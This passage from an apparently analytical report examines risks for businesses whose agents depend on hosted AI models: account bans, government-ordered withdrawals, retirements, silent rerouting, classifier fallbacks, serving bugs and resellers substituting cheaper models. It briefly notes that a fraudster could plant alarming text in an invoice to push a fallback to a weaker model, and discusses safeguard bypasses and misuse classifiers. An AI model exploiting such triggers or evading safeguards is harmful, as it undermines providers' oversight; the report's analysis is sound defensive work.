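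Agents may be at greater risk than people because a detector could misclassify some of their normal activity as use of a stolen key. The treasury agent sends similar prompts at all hours, never pauses to read the replies, and may send a burst of retries after an outage.

The reason for enforcement is clearer in the Google cases. OpenClaw is an agent program that people run on their own computers. Some of them connected it to Google's models by logging in through Antigravity, Google's coding tool, so OpenClaw was using access that Google had sold for Antigravity. Google's terms, as one customer quoted them, forbid this, give OpenClaw with an Antigravity login as an example, and allow Google to suspend or terminate the account.

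One customer reported that he had linked a paid account to see what OpenClaw could do, and later found that Google had banned him from its command-line coding agent and that the chat in Antigravity had stopped working. Another said Google had shut down his entire account without warning two weeks earlier and still had not restored it. He also could not reach the backups he kept with Google. He accepted that he had broken the terms, but thought Google could have frozen the API or the project and warned him.

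One customer also reported appealing through a form. According to the form, he would get an answer within 24 to 72 hours, and a second offence after reinstatement would bring a permanent ban. He had not yet received an answer. These reports don't establish how many people Google blocked, whether software or a person made each decision, or how many got their accounts back. Anthropic and OpenAI also take appeals through online forms, but an appeal may not restore access in time for an agent with invoices due the next day.

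The block can also prevent the importer from responding if its alerts, its scaffold's backups and its list of unpaid invoices are all in the same Google account as the model. The scaffold would send an alert when the agent stopped, but nobody could open the mailbox where it arrived. The importer may first hear of the problem from an unpaid supplier. A separate account for the agent would at least keep the mailbox working, unless the provider also blocks linked accounts.

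### Warning, breadth and remedy

| Case | Warning | Who lost access | How the customer could recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None | All customers, but only for two models | Switch to another model, or wait for the government |
| Anthropic and Windsurf | Under five days, by Windsurf's account | Users of one tool | Supply their own key, or choose another model |
| OpenAI and Cursor | 76 days, then an extension | Nobody, though OpenAI withheld new models | Supply their own key, or use another platform |
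| Google and OpenClaw users | None, by users' accounts | One customer at a time, sometimes with email and backups | Appeal and wait |

Only Cursor received notice similar to what providers give before a scheduled retirement. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 was the broadest, but it was also one of the easier ones to recover from, because customers knew the reason within hours, could use Opus 4.8 through the same account, and had a large company negotiating on their behalf. A customer whose account is blocked may lose every model from that provider at once, and has to argue the case alone. For a company of the importer's size, an account block is probably the more serious threat.

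A second provider would help with all four cases, but less reliably with government orders. An order could cover every model above some level of capability, and two American providers would then fail together. In the formula for joint downtime, this risk adds to s, the share of downtime common to both providers. The US government has already dealt with more than one company in this area. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that OpenAI gave it a mandatory preview of the GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July.

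### The power to withdraw a model at once

The first argument for a power to withdraw hosted models quickly is that if a model turns out to help people attack hospitals or power grids, each day of delay gives attackers another day to use it. A provider can stop a hosted model for everybody within hours, whereas nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. This fast shutdown is the main safety benefit of hosted models, and it would be strange to give it up while accepting the dependence that comes with them. Advance notice is also dangerous, because attackers learn how long they have left.

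Against this, a sudden withdrawal harms customers who did nothing wrong, and some of the harm comes purely from the surprise. Let C(n) be the total loss to customers when they get n hours' notice, and h the expected harm from misuse in each extra hour that the model stays up. Notice is worth giving if

C(0) − C(n) > hn

If a day's notice would save customers €10 million, it is worth giving as long as the expected harm is below about €417,000 an hour. The key quantity is this hourly harm, h, which should count only the harm that attackers couldn't do with some other model, because withdrawing one model achieves little if its rivals are just as useful to them.

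Anthropic and the government appear to have disagreed about this. Anthropic tested other models, including weaker ones of its own and some from competitors, and found that they could reproduce the results in the Amazon report. On that evidence, h was close to zero. But Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in this conclusion, and the government has not published the evidence for its own. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and new safeguards extremely strong. The eventual agreement doesn't settle the matter, since the government might have demanded a new classifier either because the danger was serious or because it needed a concession before it could back down.

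The order's scope is easier to criticise. The concern was about cybersecurity tasks, but the order restricted people by nationality, so it removed the model from users who had nothing to do with those tasks. A treasury agent that matched invoices to purchase orders lost Fable 5 along with everyone else, although a restriction on cybersecurity requests would have left it running. In the government's defence, the improved classifier did not exist on 12 June, and officials who feared an immediate attack may not have wanted to rely on the existing one.

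Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, a common way to score the severity of a bypass. The score is based on how much capability the bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could find it. Estimating h would require roughly the same information. If governments and providers agreed on scores in advance, a customer could at least know what sort of finding might lead to its model being switched off.

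*Fable's Return and Fallout* is more sceptical. It questions whether governments should intervene in releases, since the process could end up favouring a few approved companies, and argues that any intervention should follow a predictable process. It adds that other countries now have a strong incentive to build their own models or buy from less restrictive partners. Doing so would weaken the safety case for letting governments order withdrawals, because a government can give such orders only to providers within its reach.

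Private withdrawals need a different test. OpenAI cited safety when it left Cursor, saying it was responsible for how customers use Astra, but it was also in a long feud with Cursor's buyer. Anthropic had a commercial reason not to supply a company that its main rival was buying. Neither had to show an outsider that any danger was urgent. A contract that allows immediate suspension for serious misuse, but requires long notice otherwise, would keep most of the safety benefit without letting a dispute between two companies stop a third company's agent overnight.

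Even an urgent order might leave room for agents to finish what they have started. If the treasury agent has sold part of the bond fund and still has to pay the supplier, one more hour of access for existing sessions would let it complete the payment. Whether that hour is safe depends on h, and for some models it may not be. The provider could certainly improve the 404 by stating in the error that it had withdrawn the model and linking to a notice. Operators would then know straight away that neither retrying nor correcting the model's name would help.

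## Scheduled retirement and forced migration

Providers announce the retirement date of most hosted models weeks or months ahead. This gives the importer time to choose a new model for its treasury agent and test it on old invoices. But evidence from public code suggests that most developers who replace a retired model do so after it has gone.

### How much notice providers give

OpenAI promises six months' notice for generally available models and at least three months for image models and specialised variants, such as its Codex models. GPT-5 and o3 got exactly six months, from 11 June to 11 December 2026. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got only three, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, although they appear to be generally available models and OpenAI lists no safety or compliance reason next to the shutdown date. A user complained in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum that this shutdown comes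 "without required notice".

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* commits the company to at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and lists the earliest date it might retire each active model. The version from about September 2024 guaranteed each new model for at least a year and promised six months' notice of retirement, with an exception for the little-used Claude 1 family. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku were both available when those terms applied, but Anthropic gave 76 days' notice when it retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025, and 60 days' notice for Claude 3 Haiku.

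Google lists the earliest date it might retire a model and sets the exact date later, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) gives Google's minimum notice for preview models as two weeks. Google announced the end of Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 26 February 2026 and shut it down 11 days later, on 9 March.

Google also sometimes redirects requests for a retired model to another model instead of letting them fail. On 8 October 2026 it deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash, a generally available model released eight weeks earlier, and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

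A model's retirement date can also depend on the platform used to access it. According to an answer on Microsoft Learn, the May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o retired from Azure's standard deployments on 31 March 2026, almost seven months before OpenAI's own date. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a user of Google's developer forum asked why one Google platform listed 20 October 2026 for that model while another had announced no date.

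Providers email their warnings, usually to the account holder. Kim points out that the account holder may be a contractor who has since left, and several programmers in the study learned of a retirement from a 404 error. If a consultant set up the treasury agent, the importer may never see the email. A scaffold can look up the date, because OpenAI's list of models now includes an optional shutdown date for each one.

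### Why pinning doesn't prevent a shutdown

A pinned snapshot stops the provider from moving the importer to a newer version, but the importer still depends on the provider to keep the old one running. With an ordinary software library, the importer could keep an old copy for years, but with a hosted model it has only a name, which stops working when the provider shuts the model down.

A broad alias such as "chat-latest" can outlive any particular model, so an agent that uses it avoids an outage but gets a new model at a time its operator didn't choose. A narrower alias protects against outages and unplanned model changes only until its version is retired. For example, "claude-sonnet-4-5" covers only snapshots of version 4.5, for which Anthropic set a tentative retirement date of 30 November 2026.

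Retirement can also remove a fallback model that nobody has looked at for months. The automation platform Make warned users in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date. That was the Monday after Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, so a scaffold that switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4 on the Friday night would have lost Opus 4 as well within four days.

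### When developers replace a retired model

Kim's study is the first to measure how developers respond to model retirements across many applications. Kim searched GitHub, where programmers publish code, for commits (recorded changes to a program) that mention a retired model along with words such as "migrate" or "deprecated". Kim found 22,555 commits in 17,703 repositories from 2024 to September 2026 and matched 5,139 of them to an official retirement by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Of these, 3,933 concerned models that had already been shut down.

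A search like this also finds commits that only update a list of models, or that move to the model in question from an older one. Two graduate researchers from Kim's group therefore independently labelled a sample of 300 matched commits, with 50 from before shutdown and 50 from after it for each provider. They judged only 62% of the commits to be genuine migrations. They agreed closely on five of their six questions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 to 0.95.

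Of the 3,933 commits, 72% came after the shutdown date. False matches were more common before shutdown, so the true share of late migrations is higher. With b and a for the numbers of commits before and after shutdown, and g_b and g_a for the proportions that are genuine, the corrected share is

g_a·a / (g_a·a + g_b·b)

If 45% of early commits and 80% of late ones are genuine migrations, a sample of 100 commits, 28 early and 72 late, contains about 13 early and 58 late migrations. This raises the late share from 72% to 82%. Kim estimated the genuine rates separately for each provider and also got 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 84%.

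Kim's abstract overstates the evidence in describing these migrations as coming after the application had started failing. The coders classed only 40% of the genuine late migrations as repairs to a program in production. Another 45% were planned changes with no mention of a fault, and 14% were cleanup of model lists. Since 82% of genuine migrations were late, this suggests that about a third of all genuine migrations were clearly repairs after a shutdown. The real figure may be higher, because programmers don't always write down what went wrong.

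Some of the programs were probably not in use. Only 9% of the late changes came within a week of shutdown and 55% within three months, but a business that relied on a program would notice its failure much sooner. Still, popular projects did no better than obscure ones, with an uncorrected late share of 74% for repositories with at least 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) and 72% for those with none. Experience didn't help much either. In the 85 repositories that went through two or more retirements, 73% of migrations were late the first time and 73% at later retirements, though the later fixes came sooner after the shutdown.

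Public commits also give an incomplete picture. A company that keeps the model's name in a private settings file can switch in good time without leaving any trace on GitHub, and omitting such switches biases the 82% upward as an estimate for all applications. Abandoned projects may never switch, and omitting them biases the estimate downward.

### Notice length and late migration

The table groups Kim's retirements by length of notice. The shares are uncorrected. Where a row covers several retirements, the average weights each one by its number of commits.

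| Notice | What the provider retired | Commits | Share after shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 76 days | Five Claude models | 1,703 | 79% to 97%, average 86% |
| 114 days | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53 | 98% |
| 179 to 183 days | DALL-E 2 and 3, GPT-4 Turbo Preview, o1-mini, GPT-4 Vision Preview | 264 | 59% to 97%, average about 80% |
| 234 days | GPT-4o Realtime Preview | 105 | 71% |
| 365 days | OpenAI's Assistants API | 217 | About 13% |
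| A year or more, with a movable date | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1,053 | 47% |

Kim fitted a logistic regression to the commits, leaving out Google's because its notice periods are uncertain. With p for the probability that a migration is late and n for the days of notice, it has the form

ln[p / (1 − p)] = c − 1.52 ln n

Doubling the notice would then cut the odds of a late migration by about 65%. Correcting for false matches changes the coefficient only slightly, to 1.36.

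However, the table fits this curve poorly. Starting from 86% at two months, the formula predicts roughly 55% late migrations at six months, but the actual share was about 80%. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the Assistants API, the only retirement in the table with a firm one-year notice.

The Assistants API retirement also differed because OpenAI was shutting down an interface rather than a model. Customers had to rewrite code instead of changing a model name, which Kim acknowledges may have encouraged them to plan. Programmers who expect a week of work have more reason to start early than those who expect to change a single line.

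The effect of notice is also hard to separate from the effect of the provider, because all the retirements in the table with less than four months' notice were Anthropic's. The regression uses many commits but compares only about a dozen retirements. Across 13 retirements, the rank correlation between notice and late migration was −0.53, with a p-value of 0.06. Longer notice probably helps, but the study can't show that giving Claude customers a year would reduce their late share to 13%.

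The weekly counts are more persuasive evidence that short notice leaves programmers unprepared. In the week after each of three Claude shutdowns, programmers committed fixes at 25 times the average rate of the preceding eight weeks. The same ratio was 2.1 for the Assistants API and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The large jump after the Claude shutdowns suggests that many programmers learned of them only when their programs stopped working.

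### What breaks

The simplest failure is a hard error. Google Cloud typically returns a 404 for a retired model, and the feature that depended on the model stops working. Kim's coders found some breakage in 63% of genuine late migrations from Anthropic's models, 29% of those from Google's and 19% of those from OpenAI's.

Sometimes the program hides the error. Programmers often wrap a model call in an exception handler, code that runs when the call fails, and have it return a default value so the program can continue. Suppose the treasury agent uses a second, cheaper model to check for duplicate invoices, and the handler returns "no duplicate" after any error. When the provider retires the cheaper model, every check fails and the agent pays any duplicate invoices it receives. The main model still runs normally, so nobody has a reason to look for a problem.

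The coders found hidden failures in 14 of 180 genuine migrations, or about 8%. Some programs had turned the error into an apology in a chat window, and others had switched to a demonstration mode. One program that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" to everything. The true rate is probably higher, because a hidden failure produces a commit only after somebody finds it. Kim recommends that handlers around model calls "fail loudly". In the treasury agent, the handler should report that the duplicate check did not run, and the scaffold should hold the payment.

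A new model may also reject settings that the old one accepted. About 7.5% of matched commits had messages that mentioned changing parameters, such as the maximum reply length or the temperature. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) gives the example of reasoning effort, which sets how much a model works through a problem before it answers. GPT-5 accepted "minimal", which GPT-6 Luna does not support. Changing it to "none" works for Luna, but GPT-6.2 Sol, the recommended replacement for GPT-5, rejects both values.

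Migration can also disrupt an agent's use of tools. On 17 September 2026 Google replaced the preview version of its Antigravity agent and gave customers 18 days to move. The old agent created a file by calling "write_file", while the new one calls "write_to_file" and names its inputs differently. A scaffold that ran these tools on the customer's own machine had to recognise the new calls to carry them out.

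The new model may also cost more. TecAdmin reports that GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI's recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini, costs four times as much for input and 2.5 times as much for output. If the importer has set a hard monthly spending limit and forgets to raise it, the agent could pass every test and then stop working halfway through the month.

### The cost of moving

Most migrations in Kim's data were small, but the amount of new code rose steeply with the complexity of the application.

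| Application | Commits | Median files changed | Median lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 3,056 | 2 | 6 |
| Agents and other tool users | 506 | 5 | 63 |
| Retrieval from a document store | 307 | 7 | 155 |
| Fine-tuned model | 62 | 14 | 693 |

Fine-tuning means training a provider's model further on the customer's own examples. The result works only with the model it started from, so the customer has to train again when that model retires.

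The figure of 63 lines for agents may be too low. Among the migrations that the coders confirmed as genuine, the medians for agents, retrieval and fine-tuned applications ranged from 224 to 411 added lines. That sample is small, but in it agents are well above 63 lines and closer to fine-tuned applications than they are in the table. Lines of code are also a rough measure of work, because checking that the treasury agent still refuses a doubtful invoice may take days even if a coding assistant can write the 63 lines in a minute.

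Few developers seem to have tested the new model much. Only 4.5% of the matched commit messages mentioned an evaluation or a regression suite (a set of tests for things that used to work), and 11% of the commits added a line that did. Some developers may have tested by hand or kept their tests elsewhere. Those who didn't test at all would have had little chance of noticing tasks that the new model did worse.

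Retirement rarely led customers to switch to a competitor. Of the 2,236 commits that named a new model, 8% moved to another provider and a further 16% added a second provider. Most of the others moved to a newer model from the same provider.

An abstraction layer, code that lets a program call different models in the same way, was also rare. About 3% of migrations took place in programs that already had one, and another 4% added one. Migrations with an existing layer needed smaller changes than those that added one, but 70% of the migrations with an existing layer were still late. In 94% of migrations, the programmer had to edit source code because it contained the model's name. The rarity of layers and the high share of source code edits may be partly due to how Kim collected the data, since a customer who can change models through a gateway or a settings file often has no reason to make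 a public commit.

### The shutdown of 23 October 2026

On 22 April 2026 OpenAI issued what Kim calls the largest deprecation notice to date. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) lists 11 base models and six groups of fine-tuned ones. The models included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, o1, o3-mini, o4-mini and the first snapshot of GPT-4o.

The list caused some confusion. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer noticed that the list included the alias "gpt-4-turbo" but not the dated snapshot behind it, so customers had to assume that the snapshot would go too. The list also included a GPT-4 preview that OpenAI had already shut down in March.

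OpenAI appears to have shut the models down on schedule. Batista (2026), in *Fim de uma era*, reported four days later that they had gone out of service on 23 October, and TecAdmin gives the same date for o3-mini and o4-mini. By 18 November OpenAI had removed the whole group from its list of upcoming shutdowns. Its changelog records neither the shutdown nor a postponement. OpenAI sometimes moves a date, though. It first planned to retire the March 2025 snapshot of GPT-4o mini TTS, a text-to-speech model, on 23 July 2026, but now lists it for 6 January 2027.

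Nobody seems to have counted how many applications failed that day. Kim finished collecting data before the shutdown. Six months' notice did not prevent late migrations from OpenAI's earlier models, and if these customers behaved the same way, many would have changed their code in November or later.

Retirement was hardest on customers with fine-tuned models. In *Deprecation notice*, one developer asked OpenAI to keep the models that customers had spent a long time fine-tuning, and another threatened to switch to Mistral, Chinese or open models. Some customers may have expected an exemption. Digital Matters found that OpenAI's deprecations page still contained a 2023 statement that a retirement would not affect fine-tuned models, but the statement applied only to older shutdowns.

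A replacement trained with OpenAI would not have lasted long either. According to a list a developer posted in the thread in July, the only chat models that could still be fine-tuned after October were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions. OpenAI has since scheduled all four, and every model fine-tuned from them, to shut down on 14 January 2027. A customer that retrained on one of them in time for 23 October would lose the new model less than 12 weeks later. It could not then train another, because OpenAI will stop accepting new self-serve fine-tuning jobs on 6 January.

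## A different model behind the same name

Requests to a retired model fail, so even a customer who missed the notice eventually finds out. Other changes cause no error. The importer's treasury agent can send the same request, with the same model name, and get its answer from a newer version, a weaker model, or the requested model running badly.

| What changes | Who learns of it | What the response reveals | What the scaffold could detect |
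|---|---|---|---|
| An alias moves to a new version | Customers who read the provider's notices | The new version's dated name, if the provider includes it | Replies in a different format or length |
| A router picks another model | Depends on the product | Sometimes the name of the model that answered | A different name in the log, or a change in speed |
| A safety classifier diverts the request | Usually the customer | A notice, or a field that names the model | A refusal, if nobody set up a fallback |
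| The provider computes with lower precision | Usually nobody | Nothing | More mistakes, at most |
| A default setting changes | Readers of the changelog, if the provider lists it | Perhaps a different number of words generated | Shorter or hastier answers |
| A bug affects the servers | Customers, after the provider finds it | Nothing | Occasional nonsense or broken syntax |
| A reseller uses a cheaper model | Nobody | Whatever name the reseller puts there | Irregular delays and errors on hard tasks |

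### Moved aliases and the 2023 drift study

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compares the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. It is the best-known early evidence of how much a model can change under one name. A customer whose alias moved from the March snapshot to the June one would have seen the differences the paper reports.

Some of the changes were very large. On 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, GPT-4's accuracy at telling primes from composites fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 did not follow the instruction to think step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran as submitted and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%.

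The programming result looks worse than it was because the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. With the marks removed, 70% of its answers passed, so GPT-4 had improved at programming, but it had become less useful to any program that ran its output directly.

The prime number test was more disputed. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out that the first version of the study tested only primes. GPT-4 had gone from nearly always guessing "prime" to nearly always guessing "composite", which looked like a collapse in accuracy because "prime" was always the right answer. When the critics tested 500 composites, they found all four snapshots about equally bad.

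Chen and colleagues later added their own composite numbers and still found a large drop. That may be compatible with the critics' result, because the critics left out any number with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites, more than half of which are even. The March version of GPT-4 could recognise even numbers and multiples of five. It may have got those right and guessed "prime" for the rest, in which case the model later lost a real but modest skill.

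The critics also distinguish a model's capability from its behaviour, or how it responds to a particular prompt, and they saw no evidence that capability had declined. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* quotes Zou himself saying it is very difficult to call either model better or worse in general. But an agent's prompts usually stay the same when the model changes, so a change in behaviour can break the agent even if the model's capability is intact. AI as Normal Technology agrees with the study on this.

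Chen and colleagues also tested an agent that searched Wikipedia to answer questions. With GPT-4, its share of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2% to 37.8% over the same three months. The March version had sometimes found the right answer but written it in a form that the scaffold couldn't parse. With GPT-3.5, the share fell by almost nine points. For both models, more than 80% of final answers differed between the two dates, although nobody had changed the agent.

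Small changes in a model's output format can cause serious errors. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to put "yes" or "no" in square brackets, it did so 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, largely because it had begun to capitalise the word. Suppose the treasury agent uses the model to check whether an invoice is a duplicate, and the scaffold pays unless the answer is exactly "[yes]". If the model began to answer "[Yes]", the scaffold would pay every duplicate even though the model had identified them all correctly.

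Random variation doesn't explain these results. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to an opinion survey between March and June, but when the researchers ran each version twice, only 2.8% and 7.0% of the answers changed between runs. Two snapshots can't show what happened between them, so *ChatLog* (2023) repeated its questions to ChatGPT monthly and daily.

### Coding requests sent to an older model

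A router is a program that chooses which model answers each request. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 (OpenAI, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026) and used a router to limit its use in cyberattacks. Classifiers check for signs of suspicious activity and send high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cybersecurity tasks (OpenAI, *Cyber Safety*). OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic.

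When the rerouting began, OpenAI had added a notice only to a test version of Codex's command-line program, and said its other programs would follow within days. On 12 February, a subscriber who had been working with GPT-5.3-Codex since the morning noticed that it had become much slower and felt different. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a thread on the forum Hacker News, the subscriber describes switching on Codex's logs and finding the name "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11" in a reply. According to a further comment, the rerouting returned even after the user had verified their identity, which OpenAI offers as a way to regain access.

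That log entry is good evidence of a switch, but the change in speed alone would not have been. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, another user estimated that the new model was three times slower than its predecessor, but didn't know whether load was the cause and hoped the slowdown was limited to launch day.

Many claims of a secret downgrade rest only on a user's impression that the answers are worse. Vaughan (2026), in *The Silent Model Downgrade Problem*, cites a collection of more than 1,000 complaints about quality. He also says that ChatGPT can answer with a less capable model while still displaying "GPT-5.5", and that OpenAI's help centre documents this. If so, the switch is real, but the complaints don't establish which bad answers came from it, because the same model can give a good answer one day and a poor one the next.

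The thread *Why Is GPT-5.4 Mini Showing Up in My Codex Usage?* has slightly stronger evidence. Its author blamed a sharp decline in quality on silent downgrading from GPT-5.5, and had found a smaller model in their Codex usage. But a coding agent might use a small model for minor jobs such as naming a session, so finding one there doesn't show that it answered requests meant for GPT-5.5.

A customer who calls the API has a better chance of finding out that a different model responded. OpenAI says its request logs record which model was used. After suspicious cybersecurity traffic, it may also temporarily revoke access to certain models and return an error with the code "cyber_policy". For some GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI may show a message that a request needs extra checks and offer a retry with a faster, less capable model. The user can then decide whether to switch, but nobody is there to decide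 when an agent runs unattended overnight.

### Fallback after a safety classifier

When Anthropic's Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026, a safeguard deliberately degraded its answers to some flagged requests, with no notice to the developer and no signal in the API, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, which cites press reports. By 11 June Anthropic had admitted making the "wrong tradeoff" and replaced this safeguard with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. The government order that took Fable 5 offline came on 12 June.

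Users of Anthropic's apps now get the fallback automatically for most blocked requests, but API customers have to set it up themselves. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* tells them to either turn on a feature that runs on Anthropic's servers or put the logic in their own scaffold. The UK AI Security Institute supports the same arrangement in Inspect, its software for testing models. A tester can list up to three fallback models, which Inspect tries in order, but only when a safety classifier declines the request. If they all decline, or the tester has listed none, the result is a refusal.

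An operator can still misidentify the model that answered. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, says that the model name at the top of a response isn't enough to identify it, and that developers should also log the "usage.iterations" field, which shows which model produced each turn. It also warns that a scaffold may omit the fallback setting when it returns a tool's result to the model. The treasury agent could then get help from Opus 4.8 at one step and a refusal at the next.

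Text that nobody at the importer wrote may also trigger a fallback. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the checks for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and web search results. If a supplier of timber fungicide attached a chemical safety sheet to its invoice, the sheet might trigger a fallback. In principle, a fraudster could add alarming text to a false invoice so that a weaker model judges it.

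The case for this kind of safeguard is strong. The knowledge that helps a company find holes in its own network also helps an attacker, and a classifier often can't distinguish the two from a single request. If a provider could only answer or refuse, it would have to refuse many legitimate users or keep its best model from the public. A fallback gives most legitimate users a useful answer while withholding the abilities that worry the provider most. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* acknowledges that the monitoring may affect legitimate security work, and both companies say they are trying to reduce false alarms.

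The safeguard also changes how capable an agent is, and the switch may happen at the hardest step of its task. A person who reads that Opus 4.8 has taken over can check the next answer more carefully, but a scaffold runs as before unless someone has written code to treat the two models differently.

### Serving bugs and numerical precision

A provider can also degrade a model by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs that degraded its models' responses in August and September 2025, although the weights hadn't changed.

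The first bug began on 5 August and sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer prompts. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic then increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The peak on Amazon Bedrock was only 0.18%. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

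The second bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (words or parts of words) that made no sense in context. A user who wrote in English might see Thai characters in the reply, or a programmer might find an obvious syntax error. A syntax error in a call to the treasury agent's payment tool would probably stop the payment, but a Thai character in the supplier's name might pass the scaffold's checks, because the field accepts any text.

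The third came from numerical precision. Anthropic's models compute the probability of each possible next token in a 16-bit format called bf16, which stores values between 0.25 and 0.5 in steps of about 0.002. Probabilities of 0.4006 and 0.4010 therefore round to the same number, while a 32-bit calculation keeps them distinct. On Google's TPU chips, some operations ran at 16 bits and others at 32, so they could give different results for which token was most probable, and that token was sometimes dropped from the candidates.

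Anthropic had worked around a version of this problem in December 2024. In late August 2025 it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which exposed a different bug in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens. The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

Customers learned of this slowly. Users began reporting problems in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual complaints and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Willison (2025) quotes the dates and models that Anthropic had announced by 9 September, five weeks after the first bug began. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reported on 12 September that the company had found the root causes, and the full explanation followed on 17 September.

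Anthropic's own benchmarks had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An agent could likewise correct a bad step and finish the task with a few extra calls, so the importer might notice only a slightly higher bill.

The episode also shows why users' impressions deserve some weight, since users were right that Claude had become worse. But Anthropic denies the most popular explanation and says it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. A provider could save money by storing the weights with fewer bits, but nothing in this case suggests that Anthropic did so.

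### Resellers and cheaper models

The most direct evidence of undisclosed substitution comes from *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at CISPA, a German centre for information security. It examines what it calls shadow APIs, services that sell access to well-known models through their own accounts and don't document where they send the requests. The definition excludes Microsoft's Azure and gateways that disclose their routes, such as OpenRouter.

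The researchers searched the code behind research papers and found 17 such services, used in 187 papers. Unidentified individuals ran 15 of the 17. Between September and December 2025, the team tested eight models at each of three popular services and compared the results with those from the model providers' own APIs.

To identify the models, the researchers used a fingerprinting tool that sends each endpoint a fixed set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, or 46%, the closest match was a different model from the one advertised. In a trial on endpoints whose models the researchers knew, the tool wrongly flagged 3% of those serving the advertised model. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about one in a group of 24 such endpoints.

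Six of the 11 mismatches pointed to a clearly weaker model than the customer had ordered, and one to an earlier version of the same model. The other four pointed to a larger or newer model, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5 mini, so they don't fit the explanation that a cheap model was sold as an expensive one.

Two of the six are odd because their GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet scored only 2 to 8 points below the real GPT-5 on AIME, a hard mathematics competition. A model as small as GLM-4-9B should have done far worse. The services may have sent only some requests to a substitute, or the tool may have named the wrong one. A separate statistical comparison also found that the answers differed from OpenAI's, so something had probably changed. Zhang and colleagues treat a fingerprint as evidence of substitution, not proof.

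A substitute can be hard to notice on ordinary work. At one service, the model offered as GPT-4o mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In direct tests, Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.9% on difficult science questions, against 44.6% for the real GPT-4o mini, so a customer who checked the service with science questions alone would have had little reason for suspicion. The gap was wider on AIME, a math competition, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.3% against 14.4%.

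The right model can also perform badly under the wrong settings. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its fingerprint at all three services, but answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.8% through Google. The researchers suspect that the services had disabled or sharply reduced the model's "thinking", the reasoning it generates before it answers. An ordinary provider could cause a smaller drop by changing a default setting, because any request that omits the setting uses the current default.

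That explanation is a conjecture, and one of the study's results is evidence against it. Less thinking should hurt performance even more in competition mathematics, but the statistical comparison showed no difference on AIME for this model at any of the three services. The three also agreed with Google's answers on almost the same share of medical questions, between 49.57% and 49.65%. They may have used the same supplier or altered the requests in the same way.

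Safety results through the resellers were sometimes better and sometimes worse than through the official services. Under one attack, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave less harmful answers through the resellers than through Google, while under another, GPT-5 mini's low harmfulness score doubled at one service. Price had no detectable relation to the loss of accuracy, although 24 endpoints are too few to rule one out. One service charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash while apparently supplying a different model.

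These figures cover three services over one short period and are weak evidence about the large providers or documented gateways. The importer would probably never choose a shadow API itself, but it could end up with one if a contractor built the treasury agent and wanted to save on model fees.

### A change of model in the middle of a task

In the notation A = (M, S, P), a migration replaces M once, while a router or a classifier fallback can change it several times in an afternoon. The Codex subscriber of 12 February began the day's work with one model and continued with another.

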